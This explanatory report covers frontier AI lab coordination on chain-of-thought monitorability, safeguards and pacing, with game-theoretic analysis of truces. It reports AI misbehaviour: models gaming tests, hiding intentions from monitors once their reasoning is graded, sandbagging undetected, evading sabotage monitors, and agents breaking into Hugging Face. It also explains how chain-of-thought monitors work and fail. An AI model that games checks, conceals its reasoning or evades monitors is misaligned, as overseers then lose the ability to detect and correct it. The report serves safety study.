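# Coordination Among Frontier AI Labs on Alignment and Monitorability, and the Fear of Looking Reckless

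## What are rival AI labs trying to coordinate on?

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete in most respects, but their interests partly overlap on safety, because an accident with one company's model can hurt people who never used it and can turn the public and lawmakers against the whole industry. Since 2023 the labs have made several attempts, some written down and some not, to follow common safety measures.

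### The labs and what they compete for

In December 2026 the main American frontier labs are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its subsidiary Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. A promise among these labs does not bind China's leading developers, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Microsoft and Amazon each own stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI and still train their own models, but their chief executives have said they can accept others taking the lead, as Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026).

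No AI lab's lead is secure. In September 2025 Musk said that winning had never been a possible outcome for Anthropic. By July 2026 he had admitted he was wrong and called Anthropic the leader, according to *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026). That same month the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Meta would overtake Google within six months. *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports that Meta's attempt involved spending up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and a plan to double its computing capacity the following year. The article also reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and used the deal to hire researchers away from OpenAI and Anthropic.

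Spending on that scale takes outside money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported in late September that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put off a listing until the company could make safety decisions with confidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a largely unregulated race for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He adds that Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, was winning that race.

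Rivalry also limits what the labs can tell one another. When the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so because the information could speed up other developers.

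### How developers make a model, and why overseers read its reasoning

Developers build a modern language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most other techniques in the field harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

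A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks, so labs next train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a checker of mathematical answers, or another model trained on human preferences. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when the labs turned to reinforcement learning and to models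 that reason at length before they answer.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. Reinforcement learning can weaken alignment because it rewards a high score, which a model may be able to get without doing what was intended. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) cites an experiment in which a model had to make a piece of software work but instead altered the test so that the faulty code would pass.

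Researchers could see what had happened because the model had first written that it would "fudge" the test. It wrote this in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer or an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of why this text is worth reading. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and passes each token through a fixed number of layers of calculation. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only when the model writes a token and then reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Humans can usually follow the text because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

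On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning but often does anyway. An overseer can therefore use a monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. Korbak and colleagues caution that a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning at all. Finding incriminating reasoning is therefore very useful, but finding none is only weak evidence of safety.

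Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's misbehaviour from observable evidence, especially the model's chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measures for two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer). New training methods and new designs can erode both. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that better pretraining can too, because it lets a model do more without writing anything down.

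### Readable reasoning, minimum safeguards and pace

Labs might coordinate on keeping their models' reasoning readable. Suppose a lab could serve its customers for a fifth less by using latent reasoning, which runs in a model's internal numbers instead of in text. If the lab declines, it earns less from the first day, while some of the benefits go to others. The public faces fewer AI agents that nobody can check, and monitoring tools built for readable text stay useful across the industry. A rival that switches gets the savings and still shares in those benefits. Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem, in which everyone might gain if developers kept readable designs, but each might still abandon them for fear of being outcompeted. They use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance, speed or money a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable.

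Another aim is a minimum standard for safeguards and tests. Several labs have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the labs' industry body, describes one of the more demanding tests. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and assessors measure how much the model improves their success. Such a trial takes time and money, and a bad result delays release further while the lab builds protections. If a competitor with an equally capable model skips the trial, it reaches customers sooner, and an attacker can use its model instead, so the first lab's precautions only partly reduce the danger.

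Governments can narrow that gap by giving several labs the same tests. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate their models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such arrangements, dating from 2024.

The most ambitious goal is to coordinate on the speed of AI progress. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Much of the interest in pacing comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats this as already under way and proposes to track how much of the company's research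 AI performs. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If self-improvement sped up, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them, and Kaplan wants shared measures of capability to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

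If one lab held back its next model for six months, customers would move to whoever had the better product, and some researchers might follow. The other labs would carry on, so the delay would give the world little or no extra time. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior staff at Google and Meta.

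A lab that acts alone bears the burden while others share the benefit, but this imbalance is larger in some of the three cases than in others. Readable reasoning helps the lab that keeps it, since developers who read it can notice that a test is broken or that a model knows it is being tested. Safeguards can attract cautious customers and spare a company a scandal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has long tried to exploit such rewards through a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. A lab that slows down alone gains the least. Other things being equal, readable reasoning should therefore be the easiest of the three to sustain and a slower pace the hardest, though a large enough monitorability tax could reverse the order.

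### Truces, from tacit norms to legal duties

A truce is any arrangement, written or tacit, in which rival labs each keep a safeguard or hold back because they expect the others to do the same. Defection is dropping the safeguard or restraint while others keep it. A lab could defect privately by changing how it trains its models, and outsiders might not notice for months.

The loosest kind of truce is a tacit norm, which rests on shared expectations rather than promises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented on the online announcement of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that the paper created common knowledge that losing readable reasoning was dangerous, but committed nobody to anything. Such norms are also hard to identify from outside. In August 2026 Siegler observed that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back without a formal agreement to slow down. He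 thought that fear of losing control might explain it, but so might a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut spending before going public. If the labs were acting for separate reasons, their restraint was a coincidence rather than a truce, and it could end without anyone defecting.

A public pledge states what a company will do, so outsiders can compare its conduct with what it promised. The usual example is a safety framework, which the company writes and can ordinarily change on its own. A pledge is not yet a truce unless it is explicitly conditional on what rivals do.

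A joint agreement adds reciprocity, because each lab knows that the others have accepted the same terms, but it may not be legally binding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside auditing. According to Basu, President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. The terms may also be kept private. In early August 2026, the major labs accepted a voluntary framework for government review of their models, but the administration did not release the text, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

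A legal duty binds a company regardless of what its rivals do. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company restricted access to them worldwide until the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The order restrained only one lab and did not depend on other labs doing the same, so it was not coordination. A law that put the same duty on every lab would come closer to what advocates of coordination want, because a company could then comply without wondering whether its competitors would.

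### Timeline

- **July 2023:** OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **July 2025:** Korbak and colleagues publish their paper on chain-of-thought monitorability.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **July 2026:** Employees of frontier labs publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
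- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **22 November 2026:** Pachocki publishes OpenAI's pretraining loss over time and proposes common limits, capability levels that labs would not pass before reaching a safety milestone.
- **4 December 2026:** Kaplan publishes Anthropic's pretraining loss in reply.

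## How can monitorability be lost, and what does keeping it cost?

A chain of thought is useful to an overseer as long as the model needs the text to do its work and training doesn't push it to adjust the text for a reader. Labs can break either condition without meaning to, often by making a model more capable or cheaper to run.

### Why intentions show on hard tasks

A model can name the capital of Peru without writing anything first. But to find out why a large program crashes once a week, it has to form and test a series of guesses. Each step depends on earlier results, so the model has to write those results down. A plan to cheat is also an intermediate result, so if the model forms one early and acts on it an hour later, the chain of thought is the most likely place for it to appear.

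How much an overseer can trust a model's chain of thought also depends on what the developer rewarded in training. Before labs trained models to reason, users could get a chain of thought by asking a chatbot to think out loud. Korbak and colleagues point out that this text was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the chatbot wrote. With a reasoning model, a developer can grade only the final result, so training doesn't directly reward the model for leaving misaligned ideas out of its reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls monitoring this ungraded reasoning OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment training works. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look helpful and harmless.

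OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses a separate measure for each condition. "No-CoT capability" is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, which shows how much it still needs to do so. "CoT controllability" is how well a model follows instructions about the content or style of its reasoning, which shows how far it could alter that reasoning if it had cause to. A high score on either suggests the model will be harder to monitor, although OpenAI describes both as imperfect proxies.

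A more direct test gives a model tasks on which it sometimes misbehaves and counts how often a monitor notices. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses for this, along with code for a score called g-mean². The score multiplies the share of runs with misbehavior that the monitor catches by the share of runs without misbehavior that it correctly passes. A monitor that flags every run therefore scores zero, because it passes none of the good ones. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and passes 80% of the good ones scores 0.72.

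### Training that changes what a model writes

Grading the chain of thought is the most obvious way to lose monitorability. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a second model found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote that it meant to, because the penalty applied only to what it wrote and cheating still earned a reward. In a talk later that year, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Baker (2025) described reading chains of thought as highly effective for catching misbehaviour but possibly fragile as models scale up.

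Google has since measured the effect. Its safety card for the model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the grader could see the reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while the vocabulary of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. An overseer who tracked only that vocabulary would have thought hacking was declining while it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the grading caused the change, though one small run can't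 show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The effect matters in practice because labs have sometimes graded reasoning by accident, as in the OpenAI case that Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines.

Some rewards on reasoning do not reduce monitorability. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that the effect depends on how the reward for the reasoning text interacts with the reward for the answer. When the text that scores well also helps the model reach the right answer, training reinforces transparent reasoning. The study tested this by training models on different pairs of rewards in two settings, a programming task in which a model might insert a backdoor and a task that involved tracking a series of coin flips. Its classification of the reward pairs predicted how monitorability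 changed.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and try to repair reasoning by adding a training stage. It rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, so that readers can better predict that output. No monitor grades the reasoning, which avoids the problem Baker's team found. The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It is not yet known whether the method would work as well on a frontier model.

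Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning without grading it. Pachocki notes that an agent's reasoning is now interleaved with its messages to people, its exchanges with other AI systems and its use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and because the same network writes both, habits trained into the messages can carry over to the reasoning. Developers also have a reason to favour short reasoning, because every token takes computing time. Compressing the chain of thought was one way Bakker and Anwar degraded their test models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the release, attributes much of Astra's lower score on ordinary monitoring tests to this brevity, because a shorter text contains less evidence.

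Large-scale reinforcement learning may shift a model's reasoning even when developers don't grade it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that a monitor was reading them. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training both reduced it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. At the time, a lab could have concluded that its ordinary training was reducing the risk to monitorability.

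Astra reversed the pattern six months later. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the figures from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. On chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its own reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and a lead author of the 2025 position paper, said that Astra's controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. Claude models also had more control than OpenAI's models did before Astra. Because the trend reversed within six months, it is a poor basis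 for predicting whether the next model will have more control or less.

Monitoring is also harder when a model is aware that it is being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents revealed less of their reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

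Such awareness does not prove bad intent, since a capable model can be expected to recognise a test, but it does make a clean result harder to interpret. The model may have behaved well because it always does, or because it recognised the test. Awareness also gives a model that can control its chain of thought a reason to adjust it. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises the possibility that models pick some of this up in pretraining, now that the internet contains so much discussion of how labs monitor chains of thought.

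### Models that can do more without writing

Better pretraining reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's life-cycle study found that base models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predict text better, reason better without a chain of thought. UK AISI measured this ability by giving models mathematics problems and allowing them no written working. Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. According to 凤凰网科技, no model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

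The jump may be smaller than it looks. When OpenAI released Astra, UK AISI cautioned that it might have overestimated the model's ability to do mathematics without writing out its reasoning, because the model could have seen the problems, or similar ones, during training. The institute also had little time for the work. Still, OpenAI's own findings point in the same direction, and every gain of this kind increases the number of tasks on which a text monitor may have nothing to read.

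A change of architecture could have the same effect more abruptly. A model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 dependent steps before it writes a token. If a developer makes it run each token through the same layers twice, it can carry out 200. This technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Writing out its reasoning helps the model far more, since 1,000 tokens allow up to 100,000 dependent steps even without looping. But a developer who ran each token through the layers 1,000 times would allow the model as many steps before it wrote a single word. That would be full latent reasoning, which AI researchers often call "neuralese".

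In early September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and latent reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. Within hours Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of calculation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

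A factor of two is small compared with what a long chain of thought adds, so this evidence suggests that Astra still has to write out long reasoning. Some critics accepted this. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the clarification great news and urged companies to go no further. The technique has no natural stopping point, and Greenblatt, who had noted that the reported amount of looping seemed limited, had said his biggest concern was a lab scaling it up.

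### Where monitorability stands in December 2026

Astra is the best-documented case of a model becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, Astra underperformed undetected when told to do so, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk might largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

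Measured monitorability depends on what the monitor can see. OpenAI tested monitors that read only the chain of thought, monitors that read only the model's actions and outputs, and "full-context" monitors that read both, as its production system does. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that action monitors worked better on Astra than on earlier models. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting that Astra's full-context monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's across most output lengths. Astra stayed almost perfectly monitorable on some tests. The commentary finds that the decline was concentrated in tests where a frank record would count against the model, such as tests of destructive actions.

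OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is hard to interpret alongside the previous finding, because fewer flags can mean that the model misbehaved less or that the monitors detected less of its misbehaviour. The same doubt applies to any result that depends on reading Astra's reasoning, but not to its good results on tests of its actions.

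According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports UK AISI's tests of several frontier models. Many of the properties that make a model monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring worthwhile, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but it sees no sign of the trends reversing by themselves.

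The labs are difficult to compare because they publish different information, and OpenAI looks worst partly because it has published so much. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, two on the quality of the reasoning and two on how well monitoring works. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no lab had reported all four, although at least one had reported each.

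People also disagree about why Astra's monitorability fell. Korbak attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out both direct pressure on the chain of thought and the change in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the fall was larger than the trend predicted, that nobody had foreseen it, and that the effect of reinforcement learning had changed direction, all of which suggest that OpenAI changed something else. The commentary adds that everyone should hope OpenAI's explanation is wrong, because labs can agree to avoid a particular training method, but if greater intelligence caused the fall, a lab can stay monitorable only by inventing a remedy or holding its models back.

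OpenAI's November study partly supports both sides. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, and that reinforcement learning and training data written by models can increase controllability. Developers can make different choices about all of these. But lower perplexity is close to what the labs mean by a better base model, and OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. An agreement on training practices could therefore slow the decline but might not stop it.

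### Does written reasoning have to be faithful?

Some researchers doubt that a model's chain of thought was ever a reliable record of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1's did 39% of the time. If models often leave out a hint that decided their answer, an overseer has little reason to expect them to write down a worse motive.

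The usual reply is that a model needs no reasoning to use a hint. It can repeat the suggested answer, so the text around it may be a justification added afterwards. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish such text from text that carries part of the calculation in a 2025 paper whose title states their conclusion, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. METR ran a similar experiment with hints that required substantial reasoning to use, and found the chain of thought highly informative. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) cites both papers and recommends monitoring mainly against harms that require complex reasoning. On this view, a chain of thought can be incomplete or partly untruthful and still let a monitor tell a dangerous run from a harmless one.

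That reply is convincing for hard tasks, but which tasks are hard depends on the model. Astra may need no written reasoning for a plan that took an earlier model several paragraphs. OpenAI's inference that the risk stays within tasks requiring little reasoning also has a gap because, as *Astra is hard to monitor* objects, a harmful project may need a great deal of written work of which only a small part would look suspicious. In 2025 the sceptics were right about easy tasks and their opponents had the stronger case on difficult ones, but difficult tasks have been becoming easy as models improve.

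### The monitorability tax

To keep a model's reasoning readable, developers have to make sacrifices in almost every part of their work, which together are called the monitorability tax. In training, they have to give up some useful changes. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might decline an algorithmic change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. They may also have to forgo grading a model's reasoning step by step, even though doing so could itself improve safety. Once a model is in use, running the monitors takes compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost."

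Nobody has published a clean price for it. The launch of Astra does allow a rough calculation of what a lab would lose by refusing to release a model less monitorable than its last. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes a task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. Suppose that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that the user simply tries another task after a failure. Dividing the time by the success rate gives the time for each completed task:

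| | GPT-5.6 Sol (more monitorable) | GPT-6 Astra (less monitorable) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 75 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Success rate | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Time per completed task | 114 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Time for 1,000 completed tasks | about 1,900 hours | about 920 hours |

A lab that kept selling Sol instead of Astra would need a little over twice as much agent time for the same work. Most of that gap probably has nothing to do with readable reasoning, because Astra is a newer and generally better model. The calculation also leaves out what a minute of each model costs to run. So the figures overstate the burden of keeping reasoning readable, perhaps by a lot. But they do describe the choice a lab faces when its stronger model is finished and scores lower on monitorability, because the lab has no version of Astra as readable as Sol to sell instead.

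A developer could look for a cheaper compromise, such as using a smaller model that has to write out more of its reasoning and accepting slower answers. It could also add a training stage like Bakker and Anwar's, which might make the tax quite small if it worked at full scale. Pachocki hopes to combine reading the text with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal numbers. Such research also costs money, but a lab pays for it once, whereas it pays for a slower model's extra running time on every task.

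A lab in a race is tempted to avoid the tax because the benefits come early and are easy to see. A faster model improves benchmark results on release day and lowers the next month's computing bill. The harm may come much later, or in a form that nobody can trace to the missing reasoning text. Each step can also be small and easy to defend, such as slightly shortening the chain of thought or adding one more pass through the model's layers. A lab under pressure can accept a series of such changes without ever deciding to give up monitoring.

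Competitors cannot easily see where a rival has stopped because they cannot inspect its architecture. In September, they had to judge Astra from a few posts by OpenAI staff and a news story based on an unnamed source. Pachocki said then that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting." Such a race could start if competitors believed OpenAI had defected, even if it had not.

Labs also have a selfish reason to accept the monitorability tax. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same small amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. A lab that cannot tell what its agents are doing will struggle to trust them with its own research, however fast they are. How much this restrains a lab depends on whether it discovers the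 problem before it loses its customers to competitors.

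## When does one lab's defection force the others to follow?

When a lab learns that a rival has dropped a safeguard, it has to decide whether to keep its own. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can answer this fairly exactly in simple cases. The answer depends largely on how soon other labs would notice a dropped safeguard and how much looking reckless would hurt a lab.

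### One round and many

Suppose two labs decide each quarter whether to keep or drop a safeguard, such as a readable chain of thought. The table gives one lab's payoff for the quarter. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps | 3 | 0 |
| Lab drops | 5 | 1 |

If only one lab drops the safeguard, its product is cheaper and the lab that kept the safeguard loses customers. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both face more accidents.

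In a single round, a lab does better by dropping the safeguard whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the safeguard, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. Both labs therefore drop it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab forces the other to drop the safeguard, because each would drop it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

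Repetition gives the labs something to lose. Suppose each keeps the safeguard until it catches the other cheating, and then drops it for good. Let d, the discount factor, be what a payoff next quarter is worth compared with the same payoff now. If rivals take k quarters to notice, a cheat collects 5 for k quarters and 1 in every quarter after that. Honest play is worth 3/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). The truce holds when the first is at least as large as the second, which means:

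d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Quarters before rivals notice (k) | Smallest d at which the truce holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

With these numbers, ordinary impatience poses little threat to the truce. A firm that values next quarter at 97% of this one would keep to the truce even if cheating went unnoticed for five years. But d also has to reflect the chance that the race will still be open next quarter. If the firm sees a 20% chance each quarter that somebody wins the race permanently, its d falls to 0.97 × 0.8, or about 0.78. The truce then survives if cheating goes unnoticed for two quarters, but not for three.

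Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the race has a known last round. Neither lab can be punished later for cheating in that round, so both drop the safeguard. Because both will drop it then anyway, neither has a reason to keep it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A lab that expects recursive self-improvement to decide the race within a year or two is close to this position, however patient its managers are.

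The time it takes to detect a defection depends on the safeguard. If a lab skips a test it had promised to publish, other labs will notice at its next launch. A change inside the model can stay hidden much longer, as the confusion over Astra's architecture showed.

Permanent punishment can also end the truce by mistake. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, the truce lasts five years on average even if nobody cheats. Labs could forgive after a while, but that deters less. If they notice cheating after one quarter and punish it for only two, the smallest workable d rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Punishment also harms the public, because it consists of more labs dropping the safeguard.

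### What a penalty for looking reckless changes

Looking reckless could also carry an expected penalty of 2.5, from lost customers, departing staff or hostile regulation. That figure is the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage, such as a one-in-four chance of losing 10. The penalty's effect depends on which labs face it.

| | No penalty | Penalty only on a lab that stands out | Penalty on every reckless lab |
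|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop alone | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both drop | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Best choice | Drop | Match the rival | Keep |

If the stigma falls only on a lab that stands out, dropping the safeguard alone brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 from keeping it together. Each lab then does best by matching the other's choice. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The second name comes from Rousseau's parable, which Boris Babic and Brian Wong retell in Fortune (2026), in which hunters can bring down a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. In this game, one lab's defection forces the other to follow, and it also removes the stigma, since a lab that follows no longer stands out.

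If a lab's rival will keep the safeguard with probability p, keeping it is worth 3p to the lab and dropping it is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), so the lab does better by keeping it only if p is above 2/3. Suppose there are several rivals, who decide independently, and a single defector is enough to spoil the arrangement. Four rivals who are each 90% likely to keep the safeguard will all keep it with probability 0.9^4, or about 0.66. That is just below 2/3, so the arrangement would fail even though each lab is fairly reliable.

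If every reckless lab is penalized, however many there are, a lab does best to keep the safeguard whether its rival keeps it (3 against 2.5) or drops it (0 against −1.5). A customer or regulator who holds each lab to a fixed standard therefore has more influence than one who only avoids the worst of the group. Secrecy weakens both kinds of penalty. If the chance of exposure falls from 25% to 15%, the expected penalty falls to 1.5, and a lab that drops the safeguard alone gets 3.5, more than the 3 it gets when both keep it. If only a lab that stands out is penalized, the labs are then back in the prisoner's dilemma. If every reckless lab is penalized, a lab would drop the safeguard if its rival kept it, but keep it if its rival dropped it, because 0 is better than −0.5.

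Two lab leaders have described preferences that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such remarks are easy to make, and a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make them.

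### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put the choice in general form. Call the payoffs *a* for mutual cooperation, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* for mutual defection (a different *d* from the discount factor above). A lab that gives its rival a probability p of cooperating should cooperate when:

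p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

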